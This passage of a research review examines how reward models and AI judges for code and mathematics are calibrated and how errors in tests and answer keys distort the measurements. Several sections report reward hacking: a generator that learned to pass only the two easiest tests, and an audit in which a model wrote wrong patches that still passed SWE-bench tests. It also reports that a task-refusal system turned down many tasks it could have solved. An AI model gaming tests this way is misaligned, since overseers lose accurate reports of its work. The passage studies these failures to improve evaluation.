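Instead of testing a finished reward model against unit tests, a developer can train one on the test results. In *ExecuCritic*, published in September 2026, Cao and He train the generator and a judge, which they call the critic, at the same time. The two share one frozen language model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, and each has its own small set of trainable adjustments. One round goes as follows:

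1. The generator writes eight programs for a task.
2. The sandbox runs them and records whether each one passes and, if not, how it fails (a timeout, a wrong result, a bad call to a library and so on).
3. The critic reads each program, writes a short critique and then gives a verdict. Its probability of "pass" is the score.
4. Training pushes the critic to predict the verdict, to score each passing program at least 0.2 above each failing one, and to name the type of failure.
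5. Training updates the generator with a mixture of the test results and the critic's scores.

The mixture in the last step is

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + 0.5\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is program $i$'s test result compared with the rest of its group, $S_i$ is its critic score compared in the same way, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between scores and results within the group. If the critic's order matches the results, $\rho$ is high and the scores count. If the order is random, $\rho$ is near zero and they don't.

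For example, suppose a smaller group has four programs, only the first of which passes, and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Test results alone give 1.73 for the first program and −0.58 for each of the others. The correlation is 0.77, and adding the critic's part gives 2.28, −0.40, −0.88 and −1.00. The generator now learns that the second program was a better attempt than the fourth, although both failed the tests.

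Cao and He call $\rho$ a calibration check, but it measures only the order of the scores. A critic whose scores were all 0.2 too high would pass it. The check also can't help when all eight programs fail, because a rank correlation needs some variation in the results. It is still useful, since the trained system solved 48.3% of problems on average across six benchmarks with the check, compared with 46.0% when the critic's scores always counted in full and 45.2% when they were left out of the generator's training.

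The critic's calibration comes from validation programs pooled across HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench, APPS and SWE-bench Lite. LiveCodeBench and APPS contain harder, competition-style problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from public software projects.

| Critic | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, never trained | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Trained, while the generator stayed fixed | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
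| Score only, no written diagnosis | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.689 |
| Trained alongside the generator | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.728 |

An ECE of 0.061 is good, but pooling the benchmarks makes it hard to interpret. The trained generator's pass rate is 84% on HumanEval+, 34% on LiveCodeBench, 29% on APPS and 18% on SWE-bench Lite. If each benchmark supplied a quarter of the programs, a critic that only recognised the benchmark and gave its pass rate as the score would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of about 0.76, higher than the trained critic's. Its Brier score would be about 0.18, worse than the trained critic's, so on that measure the trained critic's scores do carry information beyond which benchmark a program came from. Separate results for each benchmark would show how much.

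The figures also don't fit together perfectly. Cao and He report a rank correlation of 0.71 between the critic's scores and the test results. If a share $p$ of the programs pass and few scores tie, the correlation should equal

$$(2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

which at an AUROC of 0.728 can't exceed 0.39. The two numbers presumably describe different comparisons, for instance programs for the same task in one case and all programs in the other. For three of the four critics, the same AUROC values also appear as results on another task, deciding which generated tests to trust. The ECE and Brier scores don't depend on this, but the AUROC column needs some caution.

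The critic also learned only from this generator's programs, which is an advantage as long as it judges only that generator's code. Test results would still be valid labels for another generator's code, since they don't depend on who wrote the program, but that code would contain mistakes that weren't in the critic's training data.

### What a few test runs add

Running a test gives a different kind of evidence from reading. If the test is valid, one failure settles that the program is wrong, which no score can do. A pass only raises the odds. Suppose 60% of programs are correct, as on MBPP+, and each wrong program passes any one test with probability $q$, independently of the others. After $k$ passes and no failures,

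$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\,q^k}$$

| Tests passed | Wrong programs pass 70% of tests | Wrong programs pass 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.81 |

When the FuturixAI judge gave a score above 0.9 on MBPP+, it was right 74% of the time. In the middle column, passing two tests is about equally strong evidence. If wrong programs usually fail only on a rare case, as `best_run` does, even ten passes are weaker evidence than a score above 0.9 from the judge.

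Reading a program and running it should together give better evidence than either alone, but the gain should be smaller than a simple calculation suggests. The wrong programs that convince a reader probably have one small flaw, and these pass most tests too. A typical wrong program that a judge has scored above 0.9 is therefore likely to belong in the right-hand column.

Training on a few tests also makes them less useful for judging code. The generator in the 2024 experiment earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, so its wrong programs came to pass those two far more often. Passing them was then very weak evidence that a program was correct, even though the tests hadn't changed.

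Cao and He measured how much a limited number of runs helps. The critic ranks the candidate programs, and the sandbox runs only the top few.

| System | 2 runs per problem | 8 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic trained together | 45.8% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| Generator trained on test results, no critic | 43.2% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Trained critic choosing, generator not trained on test results | 41.5% | 42.5% | 43.2% |
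| Untrained generator, no critic | 40.9% | 44.3% | 45.4% |

The joint system did better with two runs than the system without a critic did with eight or 24. On SWE-bench Lite, where a single run can require installing a whole project, it needed 10.7 runs for each solved issue, compared with 18.6. But its lead over the second row grows with the number of runs, from 2.6 points to 3.7. If the critic helped mainly by choosing which programs to run, that lead should shrink with more runs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better generator.

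The last two rows better show how reading code compares with running it. Choosing programs with a critic was slightly ahead when the budget allowed only two runs. With eight, running the candidates was ahead by 1.8 points, although its generator had no extra training and the generator used with the critic had been fine-tuned on example programs. If the tests that select a program also decide success, these figures favour running, because each run is another attempt at the final evaluation.

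### When the generator has to write the tests

Outside a benchmark there may be no test suite to run. A model can write its own tests, but they may be as wrong as the program. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate from such tests whether a program is correct. One is the share of the model's sampled test suites that the program passes, and the other is the share of its sampled programs that behave identically to it. The two shares would be equal if the model were consistent in how it generates programs and tests, but they differ in the current open models that the paper tests.

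"Identical behaviour" is also a fragile measure. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of all possible tests. On ten sampled tests, the share on which they agree will usually be between about 0.67 and 0.93. A rule that requires agreement on all ten will call them the same about one time in nine, which is mostly noise. Menet and colleagues prove that the share always has the better signal-to-noise ratio, by a factor of at least the square of the number of sampled suites, and it also chose better programs in their experiments. However, the share treats `best_run` as nearly the same as a correct program, while the pass-or-fail label separates them.

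They also prove that if a task description is ambiguous, no amount of feedback from tests can reveal what the user wanted. If the `best_run` task had not said "non-empty", a model could have written a program that returns 0 for an empty input and a test that expects 0, and the program would have passed every time.

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement of this kind to decide when a generator should refuse a task. Its system, CodeRefuser, has the generator write 64 programs and 64 tests, runs the programs on the tests and groups the programs that give the same outputs. In one version, the system refuses if no group is large enough. It first discards tests that crash most programs or make their outputs vary widely, because these often contain invalid inputs. For example, if three correct programs are asked for the Fibonacci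 number at position −1, one might raise an error, another return 0 and the third run forever.

The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Zhou and colleagues define a task's risk as the probability that three sampled programs are all wrong, which they estimate from $c$ correct programs among $n$:

$$H = \binom{n-c}{3} \Big/ \binom{n}{3}$$

The target is a risk of at most 0.2, which a generator meets if about 42% of its programs for the task are correct. Calibration tasks with real test suites then show which thresholds are strict enough. With 90% confidence, the average risk on new tasks stays below 0.2.

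That average counts every refused task as zero risk. If the system refuses 30% of tasks, the average risk on the tasks it accepts could be as high as 0.29 without breaking the guarantee, and a system that refused everything would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to whole tasks and three attempts, so it doesn't cover the verdict on any one program.

CodeRefuser does better than methods that never run the code. To meet the target on MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it had to refuse about 30% of tasks, while a method based on the generator's word probabilities had to refuse over 80%. Across models and benchmarks, the share of its refusals that were justified averaged 26.5 percentage points higher than for the best competing method. Many refusals were still unnecessary. On MBPP, the Qwen model could have solved about half of the tasks it refused within the risk limit.

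The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues calibrated on MBPP, tested on HumanEval, and report that performance held up well. It did for three of the four generators, but for the Qwen model the share of justified refusals fell from 73% when both sets came from HumanEval to 41% when the calibration tasks came from MBPP.

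## Errors in answer keys and test suites

Every accuracy, calibration error and AUROC so far was computed as if the checker's mark were correct, but the mark is sometimes wrong. A key can list the wrong answer. An answer checker can reject a right answer because of how the generator wrote it. A test suite can pass a broken program or fail a working one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while test suites err mostly by passing wrong programs.

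Published error rates are not all directly comparable because they have different denominators. If tests pass 100 programs and 15 of those are wrong, 15% of the passes are errors, but the share of wrong programs that pass could be 5% or 50%, depending on how many wrong programs were tested. The useful rates for testing confidence are $a$, the share of wrong items that the checker accepts, and $b$, the share of right items that it rejects.

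### Strict checkers and wrong keys in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three widely used answer checkers on a reasoning model's solutions to problems from four training sets. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest set. So $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is about 0.14. The checkers also rejected more right answers as the generator got stronger, because stronger generators solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down. A reward model whose scores stayed accurate would therefore appear increasingly overconfident as its generator improved.

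In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 answers that a checker had marked wrong and had two language models reread each one. They counted an answer as right only if both models marked it right. By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were right, and a check of 200 by hand found one mistake. This is a share of rejections rather than of right answers, so it isn't $b$ and doesn't conflict with the 14%. A checker with $b = 0.14$ and no false acceptances would produce the same 38.5% if the generator got about 82% of its answers right. The most common causes of the mistaken rejections were answers that included words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

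Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers without any model. She rewrote reference answers into forms with exactly the same meaning, and four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. Generators don't write these variants as often as Xin did, so her figures aren't estimates of $b$ either. They do show that two studies with the same problems and reward model could report different calibration because of a checker setting that almost nobody publishes. Xin also found that one configuration allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

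Answer keys are least reliable on very hard problems. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which is 42% of the 350 problems the benchmark must have had before. Some of these errors were in the questions rather than the answers, so fewer than 42% of the keys may have been wrong.

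Errors in keys and matching also get into benchmarks for reward models. RM-Bench creates its mathematics items by comparing GPT-4o's solutions with the MATH answer key, labeling a solution that matches "chosen" and one that doesn't "rejected". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 56 of these items, some for wrong answers and some only for differences in format. In one, the chosen solution gives a range as [20, 30), which wrongly includes 20, while the rejected solution correctly excludes it. The preference-trained Skywork model, which beat the FuturixAI judge on RM-Bench, scored 95.1%, leaving so few apparent mistakes that a few dozen bad items could account for a good part of them.

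### Tests that pass wrong programs and fail right ones

Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of samples that stronger tests reject, and that only about half of such samples are truly wrong. Both numbers come from Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026; not the Zhang of the process reward models), and they describe different sets of programs.

MBPP has about three tests per task, and the extended suite, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang had a small Qwen coding model write 16 programs for each task, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Later, during training, the same model wrote 2,821 programs that also passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 and confirmed 47.6% as wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed because the extended test was mistaken, its input broke the task's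 rules, it assumed a different convention, or the program ran out of time. The confirmed share was 69% in the first version of the audit and fell as Zhang found more faulty tests.

To calculate $a$ from this, suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs pass the original tests and about 92 of those fail the extended tests. If 44 of the 92 are truly wrong, as are all 400 programs that failed the original tests, then $a$ is 44 out of 444 wrong programs, or 10%. If all 92 are wrong, $a$ is 19%.

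Faults in the extended tests may also explain part of the FuturixAI judge's apparent overconfidence on code. The judge gave scores above 0.9 to 487 MBPP+ programs, 127 of which failed. If half of those failures were working programs that a faulty test had rejected, 87% of the 487 would be right, the same share as for its scores above 0.9 on mathematics. Half is probably too many, since some of the 127 would fail the original tests too.

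The usual benchmark for larger software tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-screened issues related to SWE-bench Lite. A generator submits a patch (a change to the code), and the project's tests determine whether it solved the issue. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) that the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks accept a known wrong patch. Rajan has since lowered the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because the tests for three of the 14 tasks first flagged had accepted only the genuine fix.

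Even the corrected figure isn't an error rate in the sense of $a$, because the model was trying to write wrong patches that would pass. A stronger model succeeded on 58% of the tasks. Rajan's audit of ordinary patches is more useful for judging labels. It covers 873 patches from a public training set, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference patch on a case that the issue describes, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. That second figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which reviews are counted. The same method gave 5.4% on a second training set and 2.3% on a third. No person labelled any of these patches, and the rate depends heavily on the definition of "wrong". Among passing patches on the leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong, while a different auditing system, TestJack,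 refuted 43.5%.

Tests on large projects also reject correct work, often enough that the general pattern does not hold for them. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 defects in the hidden checks they had built for software tasks. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

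### How label errors change measured calibration

Take a group of items with the same score, of which a share $p$ is truly right. The checker accepts the right items at rate $1-b$ and the wrong ones at rate $a$, so the share that it marks right is

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With $p = 0.60$, $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.02$, the share of responses marked correct is $0.588 + 0.060 = 0.648$. A reward model that scored the whole group at 0.65 would look well calibrated but be overconfident by five percentage points.

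The direction of the distortion depends on the checker and on the group:

| True share right | Marked right by weak tests ($a = 0.15$, $b = 0.02$) | Marked right by a strict answer checker ($a = 0$, $b = 0.14$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 17% |
| 60% | 65% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% |

Weak tests make a reward model that overrates poor programs look better calibrated than it is, and they make accurate low scores look too low. In this example, they cause almost no error near 88%, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel. A strict answer checker causes the most error at high scores, because most of the right answers are there. A reward model that correctly gives a group of answers 0.9 appears 13 points overconfident.

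If $a$ and $b$ are known, the formula can be turned around:

$$p = \frac{s - a}{1-a-b}$$

Even a rough estimate helps. In the first example, guessing $a = 0.10$ would correct the measured 0.648 to 0.62, which recovers about half of the hidden gap. But the correction works only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for high-scoring items as for the rest.

### When the tests and the reward model miss the same flaw

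The share of programs that pass their tests often differs from the share that are correct. Suppose a reward model scores 100 programs at 0.9, and 75 of them are correct. The other 25 also scored high, so their flaws are probably subtle. If the tests miss the same flaws as the model in 10 of these, the pass rate is 85%. The scores then look 5 points too high when they are 15 points too high.

Here the tests pass 40% of the wrong programs. Over all wrong programs, including the many that crash immediately, the rate might be 15%. Using that average in the formula (with $b = 0$) gives a true share of 82%, which still leaves half of the gap undetected. The program `best_run` would cause this kind of error, because a test writer and a reader can both overlook a list of only negative numbers.

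Shared flaws also make the reward model's uncertainty look more useful than it is. Suppose the example also includes another 100 programs with a score of 0.6, of which 60 are right, and the tests pass only 2 of the 40 wrong ones because their flaws are obvious. The AUROC for telling correct verdicts from mistaken ones is then 0.59 against the truth but 0.65 against the tests, because the tests miss ten confident mistakes and only two doubtful ones.

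In an exploratory follow-up reported in Zhang's paper, strong models read programs that had passed MBPP's original tests, without running them, and tried to identify the wrong ones. When small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters had written the programs, GPT-5.6 did this with an AUROC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 0.89. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, had written the programs, those two models scored only 0.59 to 0.64, whether they were judging their own programs or each other's. The judges seem to miss most of the errors that strong generators get past the tests. The evidence comes from one benchmark of short programs, and errors in the extended tests may account for some of the low figures. If the pattern holds more widely, correlated errors will become a bigger problem as generators improve.

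A reward model trained on test results is likely to have this problem. The critic in *ExecuCritic* learns to predict whether a program will pass, so it learns to give high scores to any kind of wrong program that the tests regularly accept. Those scores would look well calibrated when measured against the same suite. Passing a suite that was used as the reward is also weak evidence of the generator's ability, as in the 2024 experiment with the two easiest tests. In Zhang's experiment, a generator trained on MBPP's original tests earned rewards 8.4 points more often than one trained on the extended tests, but it did no better on new problems.

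### Whether rankings survive noisy labels

The usual defence of noisy labels is that they change the numbers but not the order, so one can still learn which reward model is better. For random errors there is a good argument for this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items marked right that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share of items marked wrong that are really right. If the label errors have nothing to do with the scores, then

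$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With the rates from the first example, $\alpha$ is 0.09 and $\beta$ is 0.03, so true values of 0.80 and 0.75 are measured as 0.76 and 0.72. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every reward model tested on the same items, so the better one stays ahead.

Model rankings also stayed stable in an audit of medical exam questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review the keys of 612 questions, and 125 of its objections stood after a second reviewer tried to defend the key. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by breaking one tie. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the same principle applies.

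The argument fails when the errors depend on the scores, as they do when the tests and the reward model miss the same flaw. A reward model that misses more of the flaws that the tests miss then gains an advantage. The argument also doesn't apply to calibration or to any rule with a fixed cutoff.

Even random marking errors can make a more accurate reward model's uncertainty look less useful for detecting its mistakes, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from one reward model to the next. Suppose 5% of all marks are wrong at random, and two reward models both have a true AUROC of 0.80 for telling their correct verdicts from their mistakes. One has 70% of its verdicts right and the other 95%. The measured AUROC is 0.76 for the weaker model and 0.65 for the stronger one, because half of the stronger model's apparent mistakes are correct verdicts that were marked wrong.

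Label errors are also correlated within a problem. A wrong key affects every solution to its problem, and a gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program through each time. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at one problem, though the problem's difficulty, which the attempts share, may account for some of it. With only 60 AIME problems, a handful of bad keys could change the result of a close comparison, however many solutions the generator wrote.

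### Finding and repairing the errors

New tests written to strengthen a weak test suite can contain errors of their own. Rajan had a model write tests meant to catch wrong patches and ran each one on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, so this check is essential. Asking an AI judge whether a new test works is a poor substitute for running it. The judge's prediction that a test would catch a wrong patch was correct in 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an early claim that this method repaired 9 of 11 tasks. Rajan's revision reports that runs confirmed one of the seven tasks the judge counted as repaired.

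The errors are concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's data, 18 of the 250 training tasks accounted for about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and they predicted fairly well which tasks those would be (a rank correlation of 0.80). A tester could sample programs in the same way before measuring calibration and focus on the test suites this identifies.

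In mathematics, the easiest repair is to have a language model recheck rejected answers, as Xu and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about three more right answers in every hundred while keeping precision above 98%. The second model should compare only the final answer with the key, because if it also reads the reasoning, the argument that misled the reward model might mislead it too.

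A proper audit samples both accepted and rejected answers, because rereading only the rejections can't reveal wrong acceptances. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. A researcher agreed with the programs on 99 of 101 accepted answers and 74 of 76 rejected ones. Calculating $a$ (the share of wrong answers accepted) and $b$ (the share of correct answers rejected) from these counts also requires knowing how often the checker accepts. If it accepts 40% of all answers, $a$ is 1.3% and $b$ is 3.9%.

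When people can check only a few items, the best ones to check are those where a confident reward model disagrees with the label, since either the model or the label must be wrong. Liu and colleagues similarly investigate a test when several independently written programs agree with each other but fail it. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer to 94 questions where no model matched the key. The reviewers upheld the objection to the key on 59 of them.

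Auditing only the disagreements is seriously biased, because every correction moves the labels towards the reward model. Among the 100 programs scored at 0.9, an auditor would confirm that the 15 failures are wrong but miss the 10 wrong programs that passed. Testers should therefore also check a random sample of confident agreements. Checking 25 of the 85 passing programs would turn up about three wrong ones, enough to show that the gap is much bigger than 5 points. The auditor shouldn't see the scores. In the medical audit, the auditor couldn't see the models' answers, and the sample included 60 random questions that every model had got right.

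Discarding doubtful items is another option, and it suits training better than testing. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a collection of mathematics problems that had many faulty questions and answers. They let DeepSeek-R1 try each problem up to eight times and kept only those where its majority answer matched the key. Their experiments on code support strict filtering, since adding problems with either weak or wrong tests damaged training. Filtering a test set this way has the same drawback as consensus filtering, because it removes the problems that a strong model gets wrong along with the faulty ones.

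Whatever the repair, it makes sense to publish results under both the original and the corrected labels, along with the checker's version and settings and the number of labels that changed in each direction. For the 100 programs, this means reporting a gap of 5 points under the original tests and 15 after the audit. If two reward models are being compared, the auditors need to examine the cases where either model disagrees with the labels. If they check only one model's disagreements, the corrected labels will favour that model.

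## What results on mathematics and code can and cannot show

Most people who test a reward model's uncertainty on mathematics or code want to use it somewhere else. They reason that if the model is less sure of its mistakes about equations, it will also be less sure of its mistakes about legal analysis, medical advice or essays, where nobody can check every verdict. That inference needs several things to be true:

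- The uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the judgment, and not from something peculiar to the test, such as the reward model having seen half the problems before.
- A "mistake" is the same sort of thing in both places.
- The reward model's mistakes in the new domain are of a kind that leaves it unsure. A sum that doesn't add up can do this, but a false fact that the model has learned as true probably can't.
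- The new answers resemble the test answers in length, in difficulty and in the share that are right.

A developer who wants to use the scores directly, for instance by accepting every answer scored above 0.8, also needs answers scored 0.8 to be correct as often in the new domain as in the original one.

### How these domains differ from most others

The final answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and almost everybody agrees which. Nearly all of a judge's uncertainty about it ought therefore to be epistemic, meaning that it comes from the judge's lack of knowledge and not from disagreement among raters. A legal memo can be accurate but useless to the client, or useful despite one wrong citation, and two good lawyers may disagree about which memo is better. A single score has to combine these qualities and disagreements. A test on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how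 a reward model treats answers on which competent raters disagree.

Benchmark builders also pick problems with short answers, because a program has to do the marking. Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A judge can therefore solve the problem itself and compare answers, which it can't do with a memo, for example, because two good memos needn't share a sentence. Du and colleagues found a link between solving problems and picking solutions, which is consistent with judges using this method. A judge's confidence in mathematics may therefore largely be confidence in its own answer.

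Mathematics problems and their solutions are common on the web, and so in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. From that text alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's figures were 0% and 2%. The contrast is clearest within a single contest, AIME, where the Qwen model restored 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems, though each year has only 30 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with about 58% to 60% on MATH500 and 0% to 3% on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward model in many of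 the experiments on step scores, comes from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Memorisation can make a judge's uncertainty look useful. Suppose a judge remembers the answers to half of the test problems. It gets 98% of its verdicts right on those problems, always with a confidence of 0.95, and 70% right on the rest, always with a confidence of 0.7. Because its confidence is constant within each half, it cannot help identify which verdicts in that half are wrong. But over the whole test, the AUROC for telling correct verdicts from mistakes is 0.76, higher than the 0.680 of CoT Entropy on PRM800K. On new problems, the judge's AUROC would be 0.5.

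Testers can check with little effort whether an outcome reward model only remembers answers. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025; a different group from Lee, Hong and Lee, who label steps by mutual information) took solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, and replaced the reasoning before the last step with steps from other solutions. A model that only remembered answers would have done as well as before. Theirs did much worse, so the scores did depend on the reasoning. The drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the 1.5-billion ones.

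Testers also set the share of right answers when they choose a generator. On MATH500, Park and colleagues' generators ranged from 23% right to 80%. If a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, 97% of its acceptances are correct with the strongest generator and 73% with the weakest. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports an extreme case, a model that got none of the AIME 2024 or 2025 problems right. AUROC is undefined for such a set because there are no right answers to rank above the wrong ones. The ECE, 0.88 and 0.90 for the two years, equals the model's average confidence. In law or medicine, a developer usually doesn't know the share of right answers, because measuring it requires the labels that are missing.

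### A calibration fitted on mathematics, used elsewhere

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their two-parameter correction on answers to MATH problems and applied it unchanged in four other checkable domains: code, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 academic and professional fields), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) and GPQA.

| Domain | Answers right | FuturixAI judge, raw ECE | After MATH correction | Ordinary judge, raw ECE | After MATH correction |
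|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The correction helped the FuturixAI judge in all four domains, though its scores on code remained badly inflated. It made the ordinary judge worse in every domain, even though both judges share a backbone and learned their corrections from the same labels.

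The difference probably comes from how each correction changes the scores. The FuturixAI judge's correction lowers every score by nearly the same amount, about 0.56 in log-odds. Its raw scores seem to have been too high everywhere, so lowering them helped in every case. The ordinary judge's correction lowers the scores and also brings them closer together, turning 0.9 into 0.69 and 0.5 into 0.31. On IFEval, that judge's scores were probably already too low, and the correction lowered them further.

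The MATH results did not indicate this. If anything, they favoured the wrong judge, since the ordinary judge's ECE fell by 0.071 on MATH and the FuturixAI judge's by 0.036. The gains elsewhere are also modest. The gain on IFEval was 0.011, while even perfectly calibrated scores would show an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance with 1,024 answers per domain in ten groups. These figures measure calibration, not whether the judge is less sure of its mistakes.

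Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran this kind of experiment at a much larger scale, with thirteen judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. The domains include GSM8K, HumanEval's Python problems, reading comprehension and summaries. Each judge wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The main results come from eight open judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper uses "harm" to mean that a correction worsened the Brier score in the new domain.

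| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Average Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt fit from one other domain | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from the new domain | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. It can pull overconfident scores towards 0.5, but it can't shift them all up or down. A Platt fit can, but its shift includes the base rate of the domain it was fitted on, which is a likely reason it did harm more often. With only 24 labelled items per fit, a fifth of the Platt fits collapsed to a nearly flat line. Agnihotri and Kapoor had 1,024 items, which may be why their correction transferred better.

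A judge that always gives a score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and even the best correction in the table only brought these judges to about that level. The low rate of harm mostly reflects how bad the raw scores were. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and better raw scores, a Platt fit from another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, had a Brier score of 0.232 uncorrected, 0.284 with a correction from another domain, and 0.180 with 16 labels from the new domain. One judge isn't much evidence, but it makes sense that a correction from another domain would help less and harm more when the raw scores are good.

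Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or an assumption about how the two domains relate. Suppose a reward model gives every legal answer in a batch the same score. Perhaps 25% of the answers are right, or perhaps 75%. The unlabelled answers look the same in both cases, so any correction learned from mathematics gives the same number $q$ in both, and

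$$\max\big(|q-0.25|,\ |q-0.75|\big) \ge 0.25$$

So the correction is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. More mathematics data doesn't help. It would help to assume that legal answers with a given score are right as often as mathematics answers with that score, but that assumption is what is in doubt.

The gap in accuracy between the judged answers in the two domains was a poor guide to whether a correction fitted in one would work in the other. Its correlation with how badly a Platt fit did was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.09 when a different generator wrote the answers. Showing that a transferred correction has failed also takes many labels. Estimating each average to within 0.05 takes about 1,266 labelled items per domain, and with 1,024 the method caught only 13% of the bad corrections. Using 16 labels to fit a new temperature helped more.

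Evidence on language models' confidence in their own answers is mixed. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model that had learned confidence from mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, predictors trained on a model's internal states in one domain transferred inconsistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics, depending on the model and the number of labels. Neither paper tests a reward model judging someone else's work.

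### Mathematics-trained reward models in law and science

A confidence signal can't do much for a reward model that can no longer judge answers, so it matters how well mathematics-trained models judge other subjects. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 solutions to each of up to 150 MMLU-Pro questions per field, then weighted each solution's vote by its lowest step score. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the reward model, the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only by about 0.3 in biology, law and philosophy, and 0.2 in history.

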